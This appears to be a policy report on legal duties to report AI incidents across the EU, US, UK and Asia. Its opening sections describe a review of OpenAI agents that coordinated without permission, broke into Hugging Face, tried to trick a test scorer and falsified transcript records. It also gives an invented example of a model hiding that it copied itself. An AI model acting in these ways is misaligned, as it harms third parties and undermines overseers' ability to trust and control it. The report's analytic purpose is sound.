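OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine its agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

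Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face had believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified the record of a command or its result in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the examples they found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators should compare an agent's transcript with logs from the other systems it used, including the victim's.

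The review was partly independent. METR and Redwood took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, agreed the scope with the company and allowed it to remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to work through the material, and they could not be sure that its analysis was honest.

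The agreed scope of the review also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The review therefore does not independently assess whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June or warned Hugging Face sooner. The evidence on those questions comes mostly from OpenAI, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

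### Response practices the cases support

OpenAI has introduced a rule that would probably have changed the decision of 27 June. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, responders had confirmed that the agents' activity was real, so under this rule they should have paused the test if the alert counted as one of the most severe. Pausing a test wastes some time and computing power, but that is much less harmful than breaking into another company.

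Restarting tests after a security incident should be harder. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that someone had taken over part of its research network, before it understood what the agents had been doing. It now plans clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Whoever approves a restart should see every earlier warning about the same agents, including those from other teams.

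OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the comparison is too favourable because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

All three of OpenAI's alerts came at a weekend, and the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. A company that practises its incident response only on weekday afternoons could easily overestimate how fast it would respond at a weekend.

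When one company discloses an attack, others should search their own records for signs of involvement, as Anthropic did. The victim can help by offering a private way to compare server names, account names and hashes of stolen credentials.

Companies should also send a warning before they fully understand an incident. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it knew only that it had found credentials Hugging Face ought to replace. That incomplete message was enough for both companies to work out what had happened.

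## Reporting duties in the European Union

Six separate EU reporting duties can apply when an AI system is compromised, depending on who suffered the compromise, what they supply and what the attacker accessed. No single EU law covers every such compromise.

Two of the duties come from the AI Act. One covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The remaining four come from laws that apply whether or not AI is involved:

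- NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of essential services such as energy, hospitals and cloud computing
- the Cyber Resilience Act, for makers of software and connected devices
- DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, for banks and other financial firms
- the GDPR, for anyone who handles personal data.

| Duty | Who reports, and what | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports | Recipient |
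|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system: serious incident | The provider (or sometimes the deployer) becomes aware of it | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk: serious incident | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
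| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisation in a listed sector: significant incident | It becomes aware | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Final report one month after the fuller notice | National CSIRT or other competent authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer: actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | It becomes aware | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Vulnerability: 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. Incident: one month after the fuller notice | National CSIRT and ENISA |
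| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firm: major technology incident | It classifies the incident as major | 4 hours after classification, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Intermediate report 72 hours after the first, final report one month after that | Financial supervisor |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation that decides how the data is used: personal data breach | It becomes aware | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Missing details as they emerge, with no fixed final report | Data protection authority |

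A CSIRT is a computer security incident response team, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. Five of the six duties have practical effect in December 2026. The sixth, Article 73, is formally in force but applies to almost nothing yet.

### Cybersecurity and personal data

NIS2 mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors. An incident is "significant" if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. Organisations must therefore report some incidents before anyone has suffered harm. They can also report near misses voluntarily.

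In the invented hospital example, the provider warned the Irish hospitals about the tampered model at 08:00 on Tuesday. If the hospitals immediately judged the incident significant, their early warning would be due by 08:00 on Wednesday. They would still be tracing the affected letters, but an early warning only has to indicate whether they suspect a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.

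Developing AI models is not one of the 18 sectors NIS2 covers. A model developer may still fall under NIS2 if, for instance, it also provides a cloud service.

Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of the Act's other requirements, and covers products that were already on sale. The Act's definition of a severe incident closely fits this year's package attacks because it includes events that could introduce malicious code into a product or a user's systems. If a company's commercial AI gateway were compromised today in the way LiteLLM was in March, the company would probably have to send its first warning within 24 hours. It would also have to tell affected users.

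The Act leaves two important gaps for AI supply chains. It does not cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, so a volunteer who maintains a popular package has no duty to report. It also defines software as computer code, so it is uncertain whether a file that contains only weights counts as a product, though a program that includes the weights much more clearly does.

Banks in the EU report incidents under DORA instead of NIS2. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious access that may lead to data losses or crosses at least two thresholds, such as the number of customers affected or the length of the outage. A bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Because the four hours start at classification, a bank could be tempted to delay that decision.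 The 24-hour limit reduces the temptation, but a bank that classifies an incident after the first day still has four hours from then to report it.

The GDPR puts the main duty on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A supplier that only processes the data for the controller must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay", but the GDPR sets no limit in hours. European data protection authorities generally treat the controller as aware of a breach once the supplier has reported it. The bank's 72 hours may therefore start long after the break-in, which is another reason to put a deadline in the supplier's contract. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the bank must tell them too.

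### The most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay", but does not define that period in days. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice details how providers can meet their reporting duties. The code is voluntary, but the AI Office can use it to judge whether a signatory complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI have signed it, while Meta refused. Providers that don't sign have to show some other way of complying.

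Commitment 9 of the code sets four deadlines for a first report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

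A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved can be enough to trigger the duty to report. Providers may group similar incidents in one report if they submit it by the deadline for the earliest incident.

The five-day category matters because the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the other harms on this list. The theft of a model's weights may cause none of those harms, at least at first. A company that has signed the code has still agreed to report the theft within five days, but it is less clear whether a company that hasn't signed must report it.

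Providers have had the Article 55 duty since August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that those with models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about security and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

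It is still unclear how serious an incident has to be to require a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion but filed no report about RubyGems, a software registry. Outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that the company could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

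Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki episode. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson who was discussing the wiki when they confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the episode, so the spokesperson may have meant the report about Hugging Face.

OpenAI's apparently narrow reading is defensible under the Act's definition, because flooding a wiki with posts does not obviously cause any of the listed harms. It is harder to defend if the agents did try to break into RubyGems, since the code covers cyberattacks. Even then, someone has to decide whether a failed attempt is a "serious" breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

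### High-risk systems and the postponement

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day deadline is an outer limit. A provider that confirms the link on day three should report then, and can send an incomplete report if it needs more time for the details.

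artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also contains a rule that affects technical responders. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This does not seem to prevent it from switching the system off in an emergency. However, if engineers want to retrain a model or clear its memory to see what happens, they should report first.

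Two exceptions narrow the duty considerably. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them, providers of many high-risk systems have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. DORA may be such a law for a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system. A similar exception applies to medical devices. If the hospitals' sorting model counted as a high-risk medical device, its provider would report injuries to patients under medical device law and would use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination against a group of patients.

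The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The regulation did not postpone Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Under Article 111, which it also amended, the AI Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Together, these provisions almost certainly mean that a provider whose recruitment tool harms someone this month has no duty to report under Article 73, although the regulation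 does not state this outright.

Article 111 will continue to exempt some systems after the rules start. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design can go on selling identical copies without ever having to report an incident under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A supplier that often retrains its model may lose the exemption sooner, depending on which updates count as significant changes.

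The regulation also changed who will receive some reports. If one company or corporate group makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it, the provider will report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems from financial institutions.

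Not all national authorities are ready. In summer 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found only a limited number of countries on the Commission's list of national contact points. It named eight, and three of those were still subject to a final national decision. A provider might therefore have struggled to find the right office in some countries even if the duty had taken full effect in August.

### The Commission's unfinished guidelines

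The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act by August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September and accepted comments until 7 November. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns.

The draft is also meant to clarify the Act's vocabulary. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies had criticised many terms in the definition of a serious incident as vague or undefined. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported that summer that the Commission had not yet published it. No final version appears to have followed. The postponement has made the final guidance less urgent, although companies need time to build reporting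 systems before December 2027.

Spain already has its own guide to reporting serious incidents, described in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. If other countries do the same, a provider that sells across the EU could face different interpretations of the same article.

The most substantial criticism of the draft is that it assumes each incident involves one AI system and has one cause. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms reacted to one another. Prices rose although nobody had told the algorithms to coordinate, and no single one had failed. The paper also cites a cyberattack in which the attacker split the work into tasks for Anthropic's Claude that looked harmless individually but did harm in combination.

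The Act's wording is broader than this criticism might suggest. Its definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system "indirectly" leads to, and a provider must report even when a causal link is only reasonably likely. A provider whose system was one of several causes could therefore have to report. The difficulty is mainly practical, because each provider sees only its own logs. Three companies could each conclude that their system worked normally and that they had nothing to report. Guidance could help by telling providers to report when they know that their system interacted with others in a harmful event, even if they can't say which system caused it.

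Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want ways for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. The AI Act already lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected breach of the law, and the AI Office can act on a complaint before it opens a formal investigation. Complaints only partly substitute for incident reports, because an outsider may witness a harmful event without knowing whether anybody broke the law.

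The final guidelines are the obvious place for the Commission to answer these points. They would show how the Commission interprets Article 73, but companies could still challenge that interpretation in court, so Fernández Ashman and colleagues overstate the guidelines' force when they describe them as legally binding.

### One compromise, nine reports

Suppose an attacker puts malware into ServeKit, a fictional library that a company sells. The malware steals customer records from a bank in France and copies the weights of a leading model from a provider that has signed the code of practice.

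ServeKit's maker discovers the malware at 20:00 on Sunday 6 December 2026. The maker must send an early warning by 20:00 on Monday, a fuller notice by 20:00 on Wednesday and a final report about a month later.

The bank discovers the theft of its records at 09:00 on Monday and classifies the incident as major at 15:00. Its first DORA report is due four hours later, at 19:00. If it files then, its intermediate report is due at 19:00 on Thursday and its final report in January. The bank should also notify the data protection authority by 09:00 on Thursday.

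The model provider discovers on Wednesday that someone has copied its weights. Under the code, it must send a first report by Monday 14 December and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

That makes at least nine reports, none of them required by Article 73. They go to a CSIRT, ENISA, a financial supervisor, a data protection authority and the AI Office. If the model provider takes more than four weeks to resolve the incident, it must also submit interim reports.

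The duplication is partly justified. A financial supervisor needs to know whether the bank can still make payments, which matters little to the data protection authority. But every report needs the same basic facts, such as the malicious version number, and writing them out for a second regulator takes staff time away from containing the attack. The bank should also record exactly when it became aware of each part of the incident, because the legal deadlines depend on those times and regulators may later question them.

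### The proposed single entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that ENISA run a single entry point for incident reports. An organisation would submit its information once, and the system would pass the relevant parts to each authority. The reporting duties would remain separate, so a report about personal data would still have to satisfy the GDPR.

The entry point would cover NIS2, DORA and the GDPR, along with EU laws on electronic identification and the resilience of critical organisations. The same proposal would relax the GDPR duty to notify the authority of breaches. Organisations would have 96 hours instead of 72, and would only have to report breaches likely to put people at high risk.

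The entry point is part of a proposal on data and cybersecurity that still appears to be awaiting adoption by the Parliament and the Council. This proposal is separate from the regulation adopted in July 2026, which also came from the Commission's "Digital Omnibus" package but amended the AI Act and rules on aviation and machinery. The proposal gives ENISA 18 months to get the system running once the law takes effect. Even if that happened at the end of 2026, organisations could not expect to use the entry point before the middle of 2028.

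The proposal's list omits both of the AI Act's duties. Cyber Resilience Act reports already have their own platform, which ENISA also runs. In the ServeKit example, the bank could send all four of its reports through the entry point, but the model provider would still have to report separately to the AI Office. Adding the AI Act would be more complicated than adding another recipient, because its deadlines are in days instead of hours and it defines a serious incident by harm to people, property or the environment. But the entry point could at least let a provider reuse facts it had already submitted.

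## Reporting duties in the United States

Two kinds of US law can require a report when an AI system is compromised. Cyber incident rules apply to AI companies, as they do to other companies, based on their industry, listed shares, government contracts or the personal data they hold. State frontier AI laws apply only to developers of the largest models, and mostly cover events that have injured someone.

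If a thief copied the weights of a leading American model and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to tell any American authority, unless it was a listed company or a defence contractor. A developer that had signed the EU's code of practice would have to report the same theft within five days.

| Rule | Who reports, and what | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
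| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure organisation: substantial cyber incident | It reasonably believes the incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure organisation: ransom payment | It pays | 24 hours | CISA |
| SEC disclosure rule | Listed company: material cybersecurity incident | It decides that the incident is material | Four business days | The public, through a filing |
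| Defence contract clause | Contractor that handles protected defence information: cyber incident | It discovers the incident | 72 hours | Defense Department |
| State breach laws | Organisation that holds personal data: data breach | Usually discovery | Varies; 30 days in California and New York | The people affected, and often state officials |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer: critical safety incident | It discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or for urgent cases a suitable authority such as the police |
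| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developer: critical safety incident | It determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | State government |

### CIRCIA and its delayed rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It sets a 72-hour limit for reporting cyber incidents and a 24-hour limit for reporting ransom payments. Because both limits are in the statute, CISA cannot shorten the first or drop the second. An organisation that pays a ransom within the first 72 hours can report the incident and the payment together. It must then send CISA any substantial new information until it declares the incident resolved.

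None of these duties applies until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending as of 11 November (MeriTalk, 2026). CISA does not appear to have published the rule since. The review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December, and National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

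CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), is still the best guide to the final rule. It would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, finance, health care and information technology. An organisation in one of these sectors would be covered if it was too large to count as a small business or met any of the criteria that apply regardless of size. Those criteria cover, for example, hospitals with at least 100 beds and federally regulated banks.

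AI is not one of the 16 sectors, but a leading model developer would probably be covered anyway, because it is a large information technology company or knowingly sells software to the federal government. Smaller suppliers could be covered too, because one criterion applies to companies that sell or maintain software designed to control access to data or to perform "a function critical to trust". An AI gateway that holds a customer's keys to many other services seems to be such software.

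### Which incidents CIRCIA would cover

Under the proposal, an incident is "substantial" if it leads to any of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of the organisation's operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver services
- unauthorised access to its systems or private information through a compromised cloud company, other data host or supply chain.

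The last result has no minimum size. If an attacker broke directly into a bank and read one unimportant file, the bank would probably not have to report it, but it would if the attacker read the same file through a malicious software package. This lower threshold makes sense for supply-chain attacks because a minor infection at one customer may be the first sign of serious ones elsewhere. But a worm like Mini Shai-Hulud could also produce thousands of nearly identical reports.

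The statute's wording on supply chains refers to unauthorised access or disruption "due to loss of service", and it is unclear whether access alone is enough to require a report. CISA's proposal assumes that it is, but the final rule may be narrower.

The duty to report falls on the organisation that experiences the incident. If the proposal had been in force in July and Hugging Face was large enough to be covered, it would have had 72 hours to report the intrusion, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents did in Hugging Face's systems, but it might have had to report the takeover of a service in its own research network, which it discovered on 5 July.

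If an organisation failed to report, CISA could ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the case to the Attorney General, but it could not impose a fine. Federal contractors could also lose eligibility for government work. Poireault (2026) notes in *US*, an Infosecurity Magazine feature, that organisations would have to keep logs and other records of an incident for two years.

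Organisations that report get some protection. CISA must withhold their reports from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators cannot base enforcement on the reports' contents. A security executive quoted by Poireault points out that these protections do not cover answers given under subpoena, so companies have a good reason to report before CISA asks.

CISA estimated that the proposal would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion. It expected 210,525 reports in that time, or fewer than one per covered organisation. The biggest cost to industry would be reading and understanding the rule, followed by keeping records and then submitting reports. Covering fewer organisations would therefore probably save industry more than shortening the reporting form.

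### Listed companies, defence contractors and personal data

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must decide without unreasonable delay, but the four-day period can still begin long after it discovers the incident. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response, so its filing may be of little use to other potential victims.

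The theft of model weights would almost certainly be material for a company whose main asset is its model. The SEC's rule may therefore be the closest thing the United States has to a general duty to report stolen weights, but it exists to protect investors and doesn't apply to private companies.

Defence contractors have 72 hours to report a cyber incident to the Defense Department, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, imposes this duty, and Poireault says it covers 72,000 contractors and subcontractors. A model developer that accepts such a contract may have to report break-ins that it could otherwise keep private. However, the clause only covers incidents that affect protected defence information or the systems that hold it, so a break-in at a separate research network may not have to be reported.

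All 50 states have data breach laws. Most define personal information more narrowly than the GDPR does, typically as a name combined with something sensitive such as a Social Security number. Many would not have required anyone to report the theft of names and email addresses from Mixpanel. Model weights are not personal information under these laws.

### "Critical safety incidents" in California

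California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three appear in the table as they do in an analysis by the California State Assembly. The examples are invented.

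| Category | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | Someone breaks in and reads, alters or copies the weights, and a person is hurt as a result | A thief removes a stolen model's safety training and uses it to make a poison that puts someone in hospital |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | A disaster of the kind the law aims to prevent has happened | A model attacks a power grid without human supervision and causes $2 billion of damage |
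| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | The developer or user can no longer direct or stop the model, and a person is hurt | An agent that runs factory equipment ignores a command to stop and injures a worker |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The model is caught hiding dangerous behaviour during ordinary work | A model used for research falsifies its logs to hide that it has copied itself to an outside server |

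ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that was already publicly available and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

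Three of the four categories require actual harm, so a developer's duty to report stolen weights depends on what the thief does later. The injury could happen a year after the break-in, in another country, and the developer might never learn that the two were connected. Even if it did, its report would come too late to help other developers find the same thief in their own systems.

The deception category is the only one that requires no actual harm, but it has two demanding conditions: the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must materially increase the risk of catastrophe. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records while taking a test of hacking ability, so the first condition might have been met. Someone would still have had to show the increased risk, and California concluded that the intrusion was not reportable.

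### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties in the state laws

Under the reporting section of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force. The developer may amend its report later but, unlike under CIRCIA, does not have to.

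The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The form is easy to fill in, but it would not give other organisations a file hash, an account name or anything else to search for.

Members of the public can submit reports too, although the office may choose not to review them. All reports are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised summary each year. The first summary may contain little, because the law covers few developers and sets a high threshold.

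Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. California may learn more about near misses from these summaries than from the incident reports, since an assessment can cover a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

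Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for them if they don't.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, also uses the term "critical safety incident".

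New York will require reports 12 days sooner than California, but the shorter deadline matters less than it may seem because the definition is so narrow. Officials in both states would already have learned of most qualifying disasters from the news.

### CISA's new reporting form

On 9 November 2026, CISA made its online form for voluntary reports more detailed. Organisations now state whether an incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). They also describe the attacker's actions using terms from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques.

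Suppose a hospital and a bank both install the same malicious package. The hospital might report "a library that stole passwords", while the bank reports "cloud keys leaked from a build server". An analyst could easily miss the connection. ATT&CK has an entry for attacks through software dependencies and development tools. If both organisations select it, an analyst can find both reports with one search.

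A shared technique only suggests that two attacks are connected, because unrelated criminals often use the same methods. The analyst would still need the package's name, its version or a file hash to confirm the connection. The form will also work better for stolen credentials than for poisoned training data, because ATT&CK mostly describes conventional intrusions. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

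CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather information. That seems optimistic for an organisation under attack, but anyone who signs in can save a draft and finish it later. Organisations can send malware samples through a separate form, linked to the report by the incident's number. CISA has not announced whether it will use the new questions for mandatory reports under CIRCIA.

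### The dispute over duplicate reports

More than three dozen federal rules on reporting cyber incidents were already in effect when CISA published its proposal in 2024. Another may follow. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026), the government had also hoped to finish a separate rule on incident reporting for federal contractors in September.

To limit duplication, CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and that agency has an agreement to share the reports with CISA. But according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, the proposal identified no existing rule that would qualify.

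CISA held four days of public meetings in June, which more than 1,200 people attended, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). Industry participants repeatedly asked CISA to accept reports made under health privacy law, the SEC's rule and other regimes. Many also asked it to drop the size test, which covers any large company in the 16 sectors. Some warned that CISA would be overwhelmed by reports of little value, or that a collection of information about companies' unfixed weaknesses would attract attackers.

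CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to changing the proposal. When participants asked for a narrower rule, its officials often asked them to suggest exact wording. Fein and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies on these rules, expect the final version to reduce duplication only modestly.

The White House has been more optimistic. In September, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Cairncross lost the job in November, while the rule was under review. His successor is Kirsten Davies, formerly the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

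The complaint is strongest for defence contractors, who already report to a federal agency within 72 hours. An agreement between CISA and the Defense Department could spare many of them a second report. The SEC's rule is much less suited to such an agreement, because a company may file days or weeks after CISA needs the information, and the filing can omit the technical details. Reports to states cannot qualify, since the exception covers only federal agencies.

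### Federal action on AI incidents

To avoid duplicate reporting, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting requirements that are at least substantially equivalent, and developers can then comply with that instead. CIRCIA probably would not qualify, because the federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and CIRCIA does not cover a model that deceives its developer without compromising a computer system.

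Congress could create an equivalent duty, or override the state laws without replacing them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to pre-empt those that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless Congress overrides the laws or a court blocks them.

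Other federal proposals focus on the period before a model's release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme. An executive order of June 2026 was also meant to give the government more information about models before companies release them. Testing could prevent some incidents, but the government would not learn from it when someone had stolen a model's weights or an agent had broken into another company.

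Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who have criticised the administration as too deferential to technology companies, take control of Congress that month. This may improve the prospects of a federal reporting duty, but President Trump could still veto a bill that created one.

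## Reporting duties in the United Kingdom and Asia-Pacific

In the United Kingdom, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, a company that discovers a compromised model reports it mainly under general cybersecurity rules. The deadline for the first report ranges from one hour for critical infrastructure in China to 72 hours in the UK. Unusually, India's list of reportable incidents names AI systems.

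| Country | Who reports what | First report due | Recipient | Does the cyber rule name AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Essential services and some digital services: incident that significantly disrupts the service | 72 hours after awareness | Sector regulator | No, but a pending Bill may cover AI agents |
| China | Network operators: incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1, 2 or 4 hours after discovery, depending on the operator | Sector regulator and police, or cyberspace authorities | No |
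| India | Companies, data centres and public bodies: any of 20 listed types of incident, if severe | 6 hours after noticing it or hearing of it | CERT-In | Yes |
| Japan | Designated infrastructure companies: intrusion, or an event that could lead to one | Set by ministerial order | Sector minister and Prime Minister | No |
| South Korea | Online service providers: intrusion | 24 hours after awareness | Science ministry or its internet security agency | No |
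| Singapore | Owners of critical systems: listed types of incident | 2 hours after awareness | Cyber Security Agency | No |
| Australia | Critical infrastructure: incident with an impact on the asset | 12 hours after awareness if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | Australian Signals Directorate | No |

Personal data laws add separate duties in all seven countries.

### The United Kingdom's current rules

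The UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines. Banks report to financial regulators under separate rules.

In the UK, an organisation reports an incident to its own regulator, one of twelve, and the regulator then informs the National Cyber Security Centre. The organisation only has to report an incident that has disrupted its service. In an example from the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025), attackers have entered a network and could lock the owner out at any time, but the owner does not have to report this until they do.

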